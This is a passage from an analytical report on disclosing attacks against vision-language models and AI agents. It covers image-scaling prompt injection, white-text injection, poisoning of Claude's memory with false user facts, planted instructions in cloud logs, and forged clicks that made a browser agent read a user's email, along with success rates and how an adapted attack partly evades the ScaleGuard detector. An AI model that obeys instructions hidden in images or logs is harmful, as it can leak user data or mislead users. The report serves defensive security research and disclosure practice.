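Guo and colleagues don't say in their impact statement whether they told any of the four companies whose products AdvDiffVLM misled. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also has commercial targets, but neither the paper nor its supplement mentions notifying a company or discusses the ethics of publication. A fuller check would also have to cover attacks such as one listed by Alotaibi and Ahmed, in which a noise generator trained on a public collection of some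 400 million captioned pictures produced images that misled commercial systems from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Zhao and colleagues used a diffusion model to draw textured scenes, such as dense foliage or woven fabric, around the shape of a hidden instruction. As in the Trail of Bits attack, the instruction is meant to become readable only when the picture shrinks. They made 300 pictures with the help of an open model, then tested them on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus. They counted an attack as successful if the commercial model reported the instruction at 64 by 64 pixels but not at 512 by 512.

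The average success rate was 58.8%, compared with 41.1% for an existing public generator that hides shapes in pictures, so someone who had never read the paper could already achieve much of the effect. The rate fell to 17.7% when the pictures were shrunk less, to 128 by 128 pixels, and to 5.6% at 336 by 336. Zhao and colleagues shrank the pictures themselves and describe the 64-pixel size as a stress test, so the result doesn't show that any of the four products has this weakness in normal use.

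A test with web agents gave weaker results still. The attack pictures led to a harmful action in 4.0% of runs on Gemini-3-Flash and 3.7% on GPT-4o, compared with baseline rates of 2.3% and 1.7%. If each rate comes from all 300 pictures, the differences are only five and six runs, which chance could explain. The agents were also told to look for hidden text, an instruction a real user would rarely give.

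These limits may explain why Zhao and colleagues saw nothing urgent to report, though they don't discuss the question. Still, a private message would have taken little effort. Each company knows how its product resizes pictures and could have quickly checked whether the attack applied.

Another case comes closer to an attack on a working product. In April 2026, Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* described a picture, made with ChatGPT, containing a misleading puzzle. Asked only to analyse the picture, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed some suspicious signs but still saved four false facts about the user to its memory, including that he was a NASA astronaut. Whatever Anthropic was told about this, the case is weak evidence about attacks that steer the denoising process, because the image generator seems only to have drawn what someone described.

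### Repairing the product and repairing the model

The four cases with some record of notification differ mainly in what the recipients could repair.

| Case | Who was told | Reply | What could be repaired | What was released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen defences (Tramèr and colleagues) | All thirteen teams, before submission | Twelve confirmed the attacks | The published claims | Paper and code |
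| Image scaling (Trail of Bits) | Google and Genspark named in a disclosure entry, no date | Not covered in the post | The product's image handling and permissions | Explanation and tool |
| InkJect (DeepKeep) | OpenAI and Anthropic, no date | None in IT-Online's account | What the assistant may do, and partly the model | A general description |
| Split images | OpenAI and Google | Awaited at the time of revision | Mainly the model | Paper, with the code withheld |

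A product's maker can remove the image-scaling flaw without changing the model. If the product never shrinks pictures, shrinking can't make an instruction appear, but users can't upload very large pictures. The product could instead accept large pictures and show users a preview of the shrunken version. That helps only if someone looks at the preview, and nobody previews the pictures an agent loads from a web page.

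Completely fixing the image handling does not stop the model from following instructions written in images. An attacker who can no longer rely on shrinking to hide an instruction may use white text instead, as in InkJect. Trail of Bits therefore considers confirmation before sensitive actions, combined with other protections against all kinds of prompt injection, a stronger defence than changing how images are shrunk.

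Two reports about Google products show the same pattern, although neither attack used an image. On 27 June 2025, the security company Tracebit reported a flaw in the Gemini CLI that let an attacker run commands and steal data without the user seeing it. Google released a fixed version 28 days later, on 25 July, according to SC Media. Trail of Bits attacked the same program, so the fix shows that Google could change it quickly when it considered a problem to be a software flaw.

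In the other report, Tenable (2025) describes an assistant that summarises the activity logs of Google's cloud service. An attacker could plant an instruction in a log so that the summary showed the user a misleading link. Tenable told Google on 19 December 2024, and Google acknowledged the report the same day. Google confirmed the finding two weeks later and was working on a fix by the end of January. It changed the display so that users see a link's full address instead of clickable words. The model may still follow the planted instruction, but its answer is less likely to deceive the user.

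The agent attacks that made news in July 2026 also seem to concern the software around the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in which any other browser extension can forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome doesn't check whether the click is real, so an obvious fix is to add that check. Adversa AI, another security company, says the four July disclosures concerned Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connections to other services, poisoned memory and browser extensions, and doesn't mention images.

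Weaknesses in the model itself are harder to remove. Retraining, the remedy proposed for the split-image attack, may lower an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. Developers can also overestimate the improvement. Most developers of the thirteen defences had tested them against informed attackers and still overestimated how well they worked. A company could make the same mistake by announcing a more robust model after retesting only the pictures it received.

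Detectors placed in front of a model also tend to make an attack succeed less often without stopping it completely. Zhao and colleagues tested ScaleGuard, which compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently in the smaller ones but not the full-size one. On an open model, it cut the success rate of their attack from 61.4% to 24.3%. When they adapted the attack to the detector, the rate was 42.5% without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. JPEG compression and four other general treatments made almost no difference. ScaleGuard didn't reject any of 110 clean pictures. It is a useful improvement for a chatbot, but an agent that controls a bank account would need other protection too.

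### What a few published cases can't show

Almost all of these accounts come from the people who found the attacks. They choose which cases to publish, and a security company has more reason to publicise an impressive attack than a report that led nowhere. The companies that receive reports publish much less. The published cases therefore can't show what share of reports get an answer or lead to a fix.

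None of the accounts of the three attacks on products mentions criminals using the published method. But someone whose calendar data was stolen might not know that the thief had used an image. Three cases are also far too few to show that misuse is rare. Even if they were a random sample and any misuse was certain to be noticed, finding none would be compatible with misuse after as many as 63% of such publications.

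The cases don't show whether publication makes companies act. According to Tenable's timeline, Google was working on a fix before Tenable published its advisory, so a private report was enough to start the work. But Google may have expected publication to follow, as it usually does when a security company reports a flaw. Separating the effect of the report from the effect of expected publication would require comparing similar reports from researchers who planned to publish and researchers who had promised not to.
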